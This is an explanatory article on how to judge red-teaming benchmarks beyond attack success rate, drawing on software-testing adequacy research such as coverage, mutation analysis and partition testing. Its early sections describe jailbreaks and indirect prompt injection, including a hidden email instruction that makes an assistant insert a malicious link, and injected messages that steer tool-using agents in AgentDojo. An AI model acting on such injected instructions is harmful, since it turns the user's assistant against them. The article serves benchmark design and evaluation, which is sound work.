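# What makes a red-teaming benchmark good beyond its attack success rate

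## What is a red-teaming benchmark, and what does its attack success rate count?

A red-teaming benchmark is a standard set of tests, each with the goal of making an AI model do something it shouldn't, such as write malware or forward a user's private email to a stranger. A judge (a person, a program or another model) decides whether each attempt worked. Researchers usually summarize the results as an attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of the benchmark's goals that the judge marks as achieved against a given model. Developers publish ASRs for new models, and researchers cite them as evidence that one model is safer than another or that a new attack works better than an old one.

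ASR leaves out a lot. For example, two benchmarks can have the same ASR even if one exposes a dozen different weaknesses and the other exposes a single weakness a dozen times. Since the 1970s, software engineers have debated how to tell whether a set of tests is good enough, and much of what they worked out also applies to red-teaming benchmarks.

### Red teaming, jailbreaks and prompt injection

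The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines red teaming as a systematic process in which dedicated people search a system for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team, formed in 2018, does this. The team starts from a harm that could plausibly happen, works backwards to the routes an attacker might take, and tries them on the whole product as well as on the model inside it. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues insist that this is different from running a safety benchmark, because a benchmark covers harms somebody has already thought of, while red teamers also look for harms that no dataset contains yet. A red-teaming benchmark covers the part of red teaming that can be repeated.

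Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests. In a jailbreak, the model's own user words such a request so that the model complies anyway. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions on a model's output. Attackers write jailbreaks by hand, search for them with optimisation algorithms, or have a second model generate them and refine its attempts using a judge's verdicts.

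In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the model is processing for some other purpose. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. In the indirect form, the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a scammer sending an email with a hidden instruction that makes an assistant put a malicious link in its summary of the email. NIST also recognises a direct form, in which the user's own text overrides the application developer's instructions, and this overlaps with jailbreaking. Most of the injection benchmarks discussed below test the indirect form on agents, which are models that can use tools such as a mailbox or a bank account.

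### The parts of a benchmark

Every ASR depends on five things: the attacker's goals, the attack texts that pursue them, the target model, the judge, and the rule that combines individual verdicts into a single rate. These can differ greatly between benchmarks. For example, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) tests jailbreaks, while *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., 2024) tests indirect prompt injection.

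| Part | HarmBench | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 510 harmful behaviours, in areas such as cybercrime and misinformation | 27 attacker tasks, such as sending a security code to an outside address |
| Attack texts | Output of 18 attack methods, including the plain request | Injected messages in emails, web pages and files |
| Target | 33 language models, some with extra safety training | Tool-using agents, with or without added defences |
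| Judge | A language model trained for the purpose; a matching program for copyrighted text | Code that inspects what the agent did |
| Aggregation | Share of test cases that elicit the behaviour | Share of test cases in which the attacker's goal comes about |

HarmBench supplies a list of harmful behaviours as goals, and the attack method under study writes attack texts for each one. The target model answers these texts, always choosing its most probable next word so that a rerun gives the same answer, and the judge marks the answers. Other benchmarks include the attack texts. Below, an item is one test, made up of a harmful goal and the attack text if the benchmark provides one.

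Each AgentDojo test case pairs an ordinary user task with an attacker task. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote both kinds of task for four simulated workplaces, then paired every user task with every attacker task in the same workplace. The office suite has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker tasks, which makes 240 pairs. The Slack, travel and banking suites add 105, 140 and 144, for a total of 629 test cases but only 27 attacker goals. The benchmark has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations, so two ASRs "on AgentDojo" may not cover the same test cases.

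The judges also differ in what they count as success. Mazeika and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if it did it badly, so a keylogger that doesn't run still counts. They chose this rule to separate a model's willingness from its skill. Debenedetti and colleagues count only what actually happened in the simulated workplace. They check this with code because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack a language model acting as judge. Under their rule, however, the ASR also depends on the model's skill. More capable models tended to have higher ASRs in their tests, and they suggest that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. A low ASR on such a benchmark can therefore reflect a lack of skill.

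### What the rate counts

For a benchmark with n goals and one attack text per goal, the formula is short:

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the i-th goal, xᵢ is the attack text for that goal, f(xᵢ) is the target model's response, and J is the judge, which returns 1 if the response achieves the goal and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all n goals. If the judge marks 30 of 120 goals as achieved, the ASR is 25%.

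*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) is slightly misleading, because it suggests a share of attacks, while researchers generally report a share of goals. The two differ once an attacker tries more than once per goal, and the ASR then depends on whether the aggregation rule counts one success in fifty tries as enough. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) instead reports the results of a large public competition as successful attacks divided by the number of chats. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 0.5%, which is low but still amounts to about 60 successful attacks over 12,000 chats.

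The attack success rate depends on the model, the attack, the benchmark items and the judge, and published experiments show how much it shifts when any of these changes.

The attack success rate (ASR) can change with the model, or even just with its settings. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a study of coding agents in physical tasks, reports an ASR of 72% for GPT-6-Astra at low reasoning effort and 94% at high effort. No model in the study refused anything at either setting. The paper's explanation is that a more capable agent is more likely to complete a harmful task. The ASR therefore reflects both willingness and skill, as it does in AgentDojo.

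The wording of the attack can matter just as much. Debenedetti and colleagues attacked GPT-4o with an injected message written as if it came from "the user" and reached an ASR of 45.8%. When they replaced "the user" with a wrong name, the rate fell to 23.2% with the same model, goals and judge.

Attack success rates vary widely between items in the same benchmark. In AgentDojo's Slack suite, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of cases. One of the travel tasks, which required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal information, never succeeded, often because the agent did only one of the two. A benchmark with more Slack tasks and fewer travel tasks would have produced a higher ASR for the same agent.

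The ASR also depends on the judge and the number of attempts. On the injection benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), the average ASR is 19.6% with a model judge and 15.4% with a rule-based check. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that attackers with ten tries still got prompt injections through about half the time.

A high ASR can therefore have several causes, and only some of them indicate a good benchmark. The items may probe real weaknesses, the target models may be poor, the judge may be lenient, or the items may be bad. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier jailbreak study, which had reported ASRs of 31% to 52%, depending on the model, without any jailbreak. They found that many of the requests were harmless, including one that asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. A model that answers this request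 does nothing wrong, but its answer still raises the ASR.

### Ranking models, ranking attacks, judging benchmarks

Researchers put ASR to three different uses, often without marking the change from one to the next.

The most familiar use of a red-teaming benchmark is to rank models. The researcher keeps the items, attacks and judge fixed, changes the target model, and treats a lower ASR as a sign of greater safety. The public competition ranked models this way, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 8.5%, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses AgentDojo to compare 13 models. Researchers can also use this method to compare one model before and after adding a safeguard.

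Researchers also use ASR to rank attacks. They keep the models fixed and vary the attack, and here a higher ASR is better. Mazeika and colleagues produced both rankings from one grid of results, averaging across attacks to rank the models and across models to rank the attacks. The averages hid the fact that every attack had a low ASR on at least one model and every model was weak against at least one attack. A model's rank therefore depended partly on which attacks were included in the average.

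The third use of ASR is to judge the benchmark itself, on the assumption that a set of items is better if its attacks succeed against more models. This is the weakest of the three uses. The clearest example is *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024), which treated building a benchmark as an optimisation problem. For safety, a language model proposed descriptions of harmful topics, ten at a time, and wrote ten requests for each. The system tested a candidate model on these requests and used the results to aim the next ten proposals at topics where the candidate had done badly. After ten rounds, it chose the topics with the highest average ASR across models, provided that they really were harmful.

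The new dataset met that criterion, with an average ASR of 0.38 across the models tested, compared with 0.28 for HarmBench's plain requests and 0.08 for XSTest, an older safety dataset. Human reviewers agreed that 98.4% of the requests were harmful, so harmless requests do not explain the gap. The search also usefully showed that most of the models would help to reproduce a past disaster if the request looked like a question about history. Looking for failures is a reasonable way to begin, because a benchmark that no model ever fails doesn't show developers what to fix.

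However, the comparison is a shaky basis for judging the three datasets. XSTest is designed to catch models that refuse too much, so a low ASR on it is not a defect. When Li and colleagues added an optimised attack to HarmBench's requests, the ASR rose to 0.45 and overtook that of their own dataset, although the goals in both datasets were unchanged.

The objective has a deeper problem because, taken literally, it can be met by asking repeatedly about one topic on which every model fails. The safety examples that Li and colleagues print cover several topics, from chemical weapons to cryptocurrency scams, but the criterion did not require this. For knowledge and mathematics tests, they also rewarded novelty, meaning that a new test should rank models in a way that existing tests would not have predicted. They dropped that requirement for safety, and in their conclusion they leave diversity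 and coverage to future work.

### Failures and faults

Software engineers distinguish failures from faults, but ASR conflates them. A failure is one observed instance of wrong behaviour, while a fault is the underlying defect, which can cause many failures. For example, if a payroll program mishandles leap years, all thousand employees of a firm may get a wrong pay slip in February. Those thousand failures come from one fault, which a programmer can correct in a single place.

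Similarly, Bullwinkel and colleagues record the weakness that made an attack possible separately from the attack's impact. In one case, a model that reads images usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when similar requests were written on an image. A tester could collect hundreds of answers to illegal requests this way. Each would be a failure, but all would result from the same weakness, which the team recorded as insufficient safety training.

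ASR counts failures, and reading it as a count of faults can mislead. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items that use three attack techniques, P, Q and R, each of which exploits a different fault. Most of the items use P because the benchmark's makers found it easy to produce in bulk. Suppose also that two models are tested on it.

| Technique | Items | Failures of model A | Failures of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
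| P | 80 | 8 | 32 |
| Q | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| All items | 100 | 25 (ASR 25%) | 32 (ASR 32%) |

By ASR, B looks worse. Yet A is weak in three ways and B in one.

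## How does software testing decide whether a test suite is adequate?

A program's pass rate has the same weakness as an ASR. A program can pass every test in a suite because the program is good or because the tests are weak. Software testers therefore score the suite separately from the program. An adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when a set of tests is thorough enough, or for scoring its thoroughness from 0 to 1. Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), point out that this measurement does not depend on whether the program's outputs were correct. ASR, by contrast, is calculated entirely from verdicts on the model's outputs.

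### When would passing tests prove a program correct?

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, replied that properly chosen tests could show absence too, and defined two properties that a criterion for choosing them would need. They called a criterion reliable if the program either passes every test set that satisfies it or fails every one. They called it valid if, whenever the program contains an error, at least one of those test sets reveals it.

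The proof starts with a program that passes one test set satisfying a reliable and valid criterion. Because the criterion is reliable, the program would also pass every other test set that satisfies it. Because the criterion is valid, the program would fail at least one of these sets if it had an error, so it has none.

Such a criterion is hard to find. Take a program that gives a wrong answer only for the input 7. The criterion "any two even numbers" is reliable but not valid, because every test set that meets it misses the error. The criterion "any two numbers" is valid but not reliable, because some test sets that meet it include 7 and others don't. "Any two numbers, one of them 7" is both reliable and valid, but nobody would choose it without already knowing about the error.

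Weyuker and Ostrand noticed in 1980 that, for any given program, every criterion is reliable, valid or both. If none of its test sets ever fails, they all give the same result, so the criterion is reliable. If at least one fails, the criterion is valid. Having only one of these properties therefore doesn't show that a criterion is good, and which one it has depends on the bugs the tester is still looking for.

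Testing every possible input would satisfy both requirements, but even a program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, that would take nearly 600 years. A language model accepts any text up to thousands of words, so it has far more possible inputs. According to Zhu and colleagues, Howden's 1976 work showed that no computable criterion meets both requirements. Researchers then turned to approximations that testers could use.

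### Code coverage

The simplest approximation is to check that the tests have reached every part of the program. Suppose a shop charges $10 for delivery. Members get $5 off, orders of $100 or more get $10 off, and the fee never goes below zero. A programmer writes this:

```
1  fee = 10
2  if member:
3      fee = fee - 5
4  if total > 100:
5      fee = fee - 10
6  return fee
```

Statement coverage is the share of statements that run in at least one test. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occur in at least one test. There are four outcomes here, because each of the two "if" conditions can be true or false. A single test with a member's $200 order runs all six lines, which gives 100% statement coverage but only 50% branch coverage, because neither condition is ever false.

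Two other tests run every line and every branch, so they reach 100% on both measures. One checks that a member's $50 order costs $5 to deliver, and the other that a non-member's $200 order costs nothing to deliver. The program gets both right, but neither test combines the two discounts. When a member places a $200 order, the program returns a fee of −$5, so the shop pays the customer.

Path coverage is stricter and requires the tests to follow every path through the program. This program has four paths, and one exposes the negative fee. However, a program with a loop can have infinitely many paths, so testers can rarely use the criterion in full. Path coverage can also miss a second bug in this program. Line 4 should say "100 or more", but four tests with totals of $50 and $200 can cover every path without trying an order of exactly $100.

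Full coverage may also be impossible. Some programs contain statements that no input can reach, and no algorithm can identify all of them. A tester whose coverage has stalled at 95% may not know whether the remaining 5% needs more tests or is unreachable.

Branch coverage is stricter than statement coverage, since any test set that covers all the branches also covers all the statements. Yet in the delivery program, the two tests that covered every branch missed the negative fee, which the single test that covered every statement would have exposed. Frankl and Weyuker proved in 1993 that a stricter criterion is not always better at detecting faults.

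The negative fee also shows a general limit of coverage. The programmer forgot the line that stops the fee at zero, and no test can cover a missing line. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call missing logic the most common programming mistake and recommend looking for it with tests based on the specification of what the program should do.

### Mutation analysis

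Coverage shows that a test ran a line, but not that the test would fail if the line were wrong. Mutation analysis checks this directly. Usually a tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the suite on every mutant. The suite detects a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original program's on at least one test.

Here are five mutants of the delivery program, with the two tests that gave full branch coverage:

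| Change | Effect on the two tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Line 2: "member" becomes "not member" | The member pays $10, not $5 | Detected |
| Line 3: "fee - 5" becomes "fee + 5" | The member pays $15, not $5 | Detected |
| Line 5: "fee - 10" becomes "fee - 5" | The non-member pays $5, not $0 | Detected |
| Line 4: "> 100" becomes ">= 100" | None | Missed |
| Line 3: "fee - 5" becomes "5" | None | Equivalent |

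The last mutant is equivalent to the original because the fee is always 10 when the program reaches line 3. No test could ever detect it, so the formula leaves it out:

mutation score = D / (M − E)

D is the number of mutants detected, M is the total number of mutants and E is the number of equivalent ones. Here the score is 3 / (5 − 1), or 75%.

The missed mutant shows the tester which test to add. It differs from the original only on an order of exactly $100, and adding a test for that order raises the score to 100%. For a non-member, the original program charges $10 for this order and the mutant charges nothing. A tester who checks the shop's rules will find that the mutant is right and the original has a bug.

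The test suite gets a perfect score but still misses the negative fee. A sixth mutant, with the "if" on line 4 changed to "else if", would have led the tester to the error, because only a test with a large order from a member can detect that change. The score therefore depends heavily on which changes the tester plants, and Zhu and colleagues consider this choice the most important issue in the method.

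Two assumptions connect planted changes to real bugs. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so real faults look like small changes. The coupling effect hypothesis is that tests that detect simple faults will usually detect complex ones as well. In support of the coupling effect, Offutt found that tests designed to detect single changes were also very good at detecting pairs of changes. But a pair of small changes is still quite simple, and Zhu and colleagues note that it is unclear how such pairs relate to complex faults. They call both assumptions very strong.

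Testers still rely on both hypotheses. Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Test vs Mutant*, cite them as their reason for limiting each mutant to one changed line. In their system, two language models take turns, one writing tests and the other planting changes that those tests miss. The system improved the detection of real faults by 8.56% over the best earlier method based on language models. Chang and colleagues tell the second model not to produce equivalent mutants, but they don't subtract any it still produces, so each one permanently lowers the suite's score.

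Removing equivalent mutants properly takes a lot of work because no algorithm can recognise all of them, so people have to examine the surviving mutants by hand. In one set of experiments that Zhu and colleagues cite, 8.8% of mutants were equivalent on average. The total number of mutants also grows roughly with the square of the program's length.

Mutation analysis can compare test suites even when the program has no bugs to find. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had AI agents build programs and write tests for them. The programs were correct, so the tests passed, but passing was little evidence that the tests were good. When Sion and April planted 46 faults, tests written by a separate agent that had not seen the builders' work caught more of them than the builders' own tests did. Two red-teaming benchmarks on which a model has an ASR of 0% could also differ in their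 ability to detect faults, and ASR would not reveal the difference.

### Is ASR an adequacy score?

With many adequacy criteria available, researchers began to ask what properties every reasonable one should have. *Axiomatizing software test data adequacy* (Weyuker, 1986) proposed a list of axioms and found that only two of five existing criteria satisfied them all.

Weyuker treated a criterion as a stopping rule, under which a test set is either adequate or not. Setting a threshold turns any score into a stopping rule. For example, a researcher who takes a high ASR as the sign of a good benchmark might call a benchmark adequate for a model if its ASR on that model is at least 50%. The table shows whether this rule satisfies four of Weyuker's 1986 axioms and the complexity axiom she added in 1988.

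| Axiom | What it requires | Does the ASR rule meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Every program has some adequate test set | No. If a model resists every attack, no benchmark for it is adequate |
| Non-exhaustive applicability | At least one program has an adequate test set that omits some inputs | Yes |
| Monotonicity | An adequate test set stays adequate when it gains more tests | No. Items that the model resists lower the ASR |
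| Inadequate empty set | Having no tests is never adequate | Only by convention, since 0/0 has no value |
| Complexity | For every n, there is a program for which n tests can be enough but n − 1 cannot | No. One successful attack already gives an ASR of 100% |

Monotonicity matters most for people who build benchmarks. If a model fails 60 of 100 items, the ASR is 60% and the benchmark counts as adequate. If the builders then add 40 items on a new kind of attack and the model resists them all, the ASR falls to 43% and the benchmark no longer qualifies, even though it still contains every original item and now covers more. To keep the score up, the builders would have to delete the new items.

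The complexity axiom shows that the 50% threshold never requires more than one item. Whenever a large benchmark passes, any one of its successful items would also pass by itself, with a perfect score.

The original version of mutation analysis also broke monotonicity. It counted a test set as adequate only if the program gave the right answer on every test, so adding a test that revealed a bug could make an adequate set inadequate. Weyuker recommended dropping this condition because it wasn't essential to the method. ASR has the opposite problem, since it falls when the program behaves well, and the same remedy isn't available because ASR is calculated from the verdicts on the program's behavior.

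Some researchers objected that Weyuker's axioms were too weak to distinguish between most criteria. If so, the axioms are only a minimum standard, and ASR's failure to meet three of these five is more significant.

In 1993, Zhu and Hall proposed axioms for scores between 0 and 1, which suit ASR better because they need no threshold. An empty test set must score 0, and the set of all possible inputs must score 1. Adding tests must never lower the score. As a test set grows towards some larger set, its score must approach that set's score. Returns must also diminish, so that a test adds no more to a large set's score than it would to the score of a smaller set contained in it.

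ASR breaks this last rule too. If a benchmark has one item and the attack succeeds on it, adding another successful item leaves the ASR at 100%. If the original benchmark also had nine items that the model resists, its ASR would be 10%, and adding the same successful item would raise it to 18%. If a benchmark contained every possible input, its ASR would be the model's overall failure rate, which is 100% only if the model fails every time.

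If testers leave out unreachable code, statement coverage avoids these problems because each statement counts only once. A test that runs the same lines as an earlier one doesn't raise coverage, and no test can lower it. Counting the different faults that a benchmark exposes has the same advantage. In the earlier example with techniques P, Q and R, adding a thousand items that model A resists would leave its count at three faults but lower its ASR from 25% to about 2%.

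### Partition testing and random testing

Benchmark builders often sort their goals into categories, such as cybercrime and misinformation, and try to include some of each. Software testers call this partition testing. They divide the possible inputs into classes, expecting the program to treat all inputs in a class alike, then test each class. The alternative, random testing, ignores the classes and samples from all possible inputs.

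Dividing the inputs seems obviously better, but it depends on where the failures are. Suppose a fraction pᵢ of the inputs belongs to class i, and the program fails on a fraction θᵢ of that class. Its overall failure rate θ is then the sum of pᵢθᵢ over all the classes. The chances of seeing at least one failure are:

random testing, n tests: 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

partition testing, nᵢ tests in class i: 1 − Π(1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ

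where Π means multiplying the terms for all the classes together.

In the same benchmark, techniques P, Q and R can serve as classes of 80, 15 and 5 items. Model A fails 10%, 80% and 100% of the items in these classes, respectively, and model B fails 40%, 0% and 0%. Suppose a tester can run only three tests, and either draws them at random from the whole benchmark, with repeats allowed, or takes one from each class.

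| | Three at random | One from each class |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: chance of at least one failure | 58% | 100% |
| Model A: expected number of faults exposed | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Model B: chance of at least one failure | 69% | 40% |
| Model B: expected number of faults exposed | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Dividing the items into classes helps a lot with model A, whose worst weaknesses are in small classes that random draws usually miss. But it makes testing worse for model B, because two of the three tests go to classes where the model never fails.

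Duran and Ntafos compared the two methods in a 1984 simulation. They gave each class a 2% chance of failing almost always, and otherwise a failure rate below 5%. Partition testing had only a slight advantage. With 25 classes and one test in each, it did as well as 32 random tests, and 100 random tests beat 50 partition tests. Since random tests often take less work to produce, they concluded that random testing could be more efficient.

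Hamlet and Taylor found this so counterintuitive that they tried to overturn it. They varied the number of classes, the number of tests per class and the failure rates, but under the same basic model random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. Making the classes more uniform, so that nearly all the inputs in a class passed or nearly all failed, helped partition testing only slightly. The gap widened when they made the failure-prone classes harder to hit at random, as in model A.

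They also worked out how much worse random testing can do than partition testing when a random input is equally likely to fall in any class and each class gets one partition test. In the worst case, every input in one class fails and no input in the others does. With 1,000 classes, partition testing is certain to find the failure, while 1,000 random tests find it 63% of the time.

Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing helps only when it puts more tests where failures are likely. Similarly, dividing a red-teaming benchmark into harm categories does little to find failures unless the categories separate what the model handles badly from what it handles well. A model might refuse plain-English requests about weapons and fraud equally reliably, but fail on both when an attacker uses a particular technique. Grouping tests by technique would then be more useful than grouping them by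 harm.

If a tester doesn't know where the failures are, it is safer to give each class a number of tests proportional to its share of the inputs. When those numbers are all whole, the chance of finding a failure is never lower than with random testing, whatever the failure rates are. *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing* (Ntafos, 2001) describes how later research moved towards this method.

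Tsoukalas and colleagues showed in 1993 that, if testing has found no failures, it is best to allocate tests in proportion to each class's share of the inputs multiplied by the cost of a failure there. A class with 1% of the inputs and failures fifty times as costly should get as many tests as an ordinary class with 50%. A benchmark builder could use this rule to justify including many items on rare but catastrophic requests.

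Such a benchmark would not be a fair sample of how people use the model. Hamlet and Taylor argue that testers have to choose between finding failures, which calls for strange inputs that are likely to cause trouble, and gaining confidence in a program's everyday performance, which calls for inputs that resemble ordinary use. Almost all red-teaming items are chosen to cause trouble, so an ASR of 5% does not mean that the model misbehaves in 5% of conversations. Items chosen to expose a particular fault also lose their value once developers have fixed it, because the model will then pass them, and Hamlet and Taylor see no reason to treat those passes as evidence about anything else.

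## Do adequacy scores predict whether real bugs are found?

An adequacy score is useful only if test suites that score higher also find more bugs. Researchers can't check this directly because they don't know how many bugs a program still contains, so they take bugs that developers have already found, or plant some, and test whether higher-scoring suites detect more of them. They have done this since the 1990s, with conflicting results.

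Most of the studies report correlations. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relationship. On the scale several of the studies use, values below 0.4 are weak, 0.4 to 0.7 moderate, and anything higher strong. Some studies report Pearson's r, which measures how closely the relationship follows a straight line, and others report Kendall's τ, which measures how consistently two scores rank the test suites in the same order.

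### How suite size can create a correlation

A suite with more tests usually runs more of the program and also finds more bugs. Coverage and bug detection can therefore rise together even if coverage adds nothing to what a tester could learn by counting the tests. Here are eight imaginary suites for a program with 20 known bugs:

| Suite | Tests | Coverage | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30% | 2 |
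| 2 | 10 | 30% | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 40% | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| 5 | 100 | 70% | 12 |
| 6 | 100 | 70% | 14 |
| 7 | 100 | 80% | 12 |
| 8 | 100 | 80% | 14 |

Across all eight suites, the correlation (Pearson's r) between coverage and bugs found is 0.95. Among the four small suites it is zero, because those with 40% coverage find no more bugs on average than those with 30%. It is also zero among the four large suites. If the number of tests drives both coverage and bug detection, it is a confounder, and the usual remedy is to compare only suites of the same size.

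### Coverage and planted bugs

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, applied this remedy to five large Java programs. The largest had over 700,000 lines, whereas most earlier studies had used programs of under 6,000. For each program, they randomly drew 1,000 suites of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on) from the developers' own tests, for a total of 31,000 suites across the five programs. They then measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it detected.

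Across suites of all sizes, Kendall's τ between coverage and the share of mutants detected was between 0.79 and 0.95, depending on the program and coverage type. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was always lower, but the drop varied widely. For Joda Time, a date-handling library, it fell from 0.85 to about zero. For Apache POI, which processes Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the suite size and coverage type.

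Inozemtseva and Holmes's results also depended on how they scored the suites. A suite can't detect a mutant in a line it never runs, so higher coverage almost automatically raises the share of all mutants detected. They therefore also calculated the share detected among only the mutants in lines the suite ran, which shows how carefully the suite checks the code it runs. With suite size fixed, coverage generally correlated only weakly with this second score. They concluded that low coverage is a useful warning but high coverage is not evidence of a good suite.

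Their random suites rarely reached the very high coverage at which some earlier researchers had found the link first appears. They also assumed that any mutant the developers' full suite missed was equivalent to the original program, so they excluded up to 35% of the mutants, some of which a better test might have detected.

At the same conference, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) reported in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* that statement coverage predicted mutant detection well, and better than stricter kinds of coverage did. They compared suites from hundreds of different projects, arguing that developers usually want to know whether the suite they have is any good and rarely choose between several for one program. The two results are compatible, because a project with 90% coverage may well have better tests than one with 40%, even if coverage can't identify the better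 of two equally large suites for the same program.

Whether coverage predicts effectiveness also depends on the type of test. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) describes a test that starts a counter at 0, adds 6 and checks that the result is even. The test runs every line and branch, but it still passes if a programmer deletes the code that does the adding, because 0 is also even. The researchers emptied the methods (named blocks of code) in 14 Java projects one at a time and looked for cases in which every test still passed. Such cases were acceptably rare with unit tests, which check one small piece of code, but not with system tests, which run much of the program and check only the end result. The researchers concluded that coverage is a valid sign of effectiveness only for unit tests.

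### Do planted bugs stand in for real ones?

Inozemtseva and Holmes, like Gopinath and colleagues, judged test suites by the mutants they detected, which assumes that mutants resemble real bugs. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) tested this assumption in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, using 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they prepared two versions of the program that differed only in the fix. They also built 480 pairs of test suites. In each pair, one suite had a single new or strengthened test that exposed the fault.

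If mutants are a good substitute, the test that exposes the real fault should also detect some mutants that the other suite missed. This happened for 73% of the faults. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger rules for planting changes. The remaining 17% did not correspond to mutants, which Just and colleagues consider an inherent limit of the method.

Coverage did worse. In 258 of the 480 pairs, the test that exposed the fault didn't raise statement coverage, so a developer who kept only tests that raised coverage would have discarded more than half of these tests. Just and colleagues also generated about 35,000 suites with automatic tools and found that detection of real faults correlated more strongly with mutation score than with statement coverage, but they did not hold suite size fixed.

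Papadakis, Shin and colleagues controlled for test suite size in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018). They used 231 real faults in five Java programs and a smaller set in four C programs. For each Java fault, they pooled the developers' tests with machine-generated ones and drew 10,000 random suites at each of 20 sizes, from 2.5% to 50% of the pool. The correlation between mutation score and detection of the real fault was moderate to strong when they ignored suite size, but weak or negligible when they held it constant.

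Yet the suites with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size. Papadakis and colleagues offer two explanations. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, so most of the score was noise. The relationship may also be nonlinear, with most of the benefit at the highest scores. Testers can therefore gain a lot by raising the score as far as possible, but a small difference between two ordinary suites is weak evidence that the higher-scoring one finds more real faults.

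### Does fixing the size mislead?

In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), Chen, Gopinath and colleagues tried to resolve the dispute. The team included researchers from both sides, Holmes and Just, and argued that drawing random suites of a fixed size is the wrong experiment.

One objection to comparing only suites of equal size is that developers may aim for higher coverage rather than a set number of tests, write more tests to reach it, and find more bugs as a result. Suppose the team behind the 100-test suites in the table wrote that many because it wanted at least 70% coverage. The coverage target would then have led the team to find the extra bugs, but a comparison of equally large suites would hide this. A correlation that disappears when size is fixed fits this explanation as well as it fits confounding.

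Chen and colleagues also identified a statistical problem. For a single fault, each suite either detects it or doesn't. If nearly all suites do, there is hardly any variation left for the mutation score to predict, and the correlation must be small. For scores that follow a normal distribution, the highest possible Pearson correlation is:

r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

Here p is the share of suites that detect the fault, and z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The maximum correlation is about 0.8 if half the suites detect the fault, 0.58 if 90% do, and 0.27 if 99% do. A researcher using the usual scale could therefore call a correlation weak when it is as high as possible.

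This happened often in the data from the 2018 study. For a fault called Closure-100, only 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool detected the bug, but a random tenth of the pool still had a 91% chance of including at least one of them. Chen and colleagues recalculated the correlations for several faults:

| Fault | Share of tests that detect it | Correlation, suites of 5% of the pool | Correlation, suites of 20% of the pool | Correlation, suites of mixed sizes |
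|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart-24 | 42% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Closure-100 | 0.38% | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Lang-51 | 0.01% | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.39 |

Fixing suite size strengthened the correlation for Lang-51, a fault that only one test in the pool detects. If size were simply a confounder, fixing it should have weakened the correlation for every fault. The zeros for Chart-24 mean only that every suite drawn at those sizes detected the fault.

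The statistical objection to the 2018 result is convincing, but it does not apply directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured effectiveness as the share of mutants detected rather than as a yes-or-no outcome. The main objection to their result is that real testers don't build suites by drawing tests at random.

Chen and colleagues proposed a more realistic comparison. They drew tests in random order, kept only those that raised the suite's coverage or mutation score, and compared the growing suite with random suites of the same size. They repeated this 100 times for each of the 231 Java faults. On average, suites built using either measure found more faults than random suites. Until coverage was complete, it was at least as good a guide as mutation score. The best strategy was to choose tests by coverage first and then by mutation score.

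### Tests written by language models

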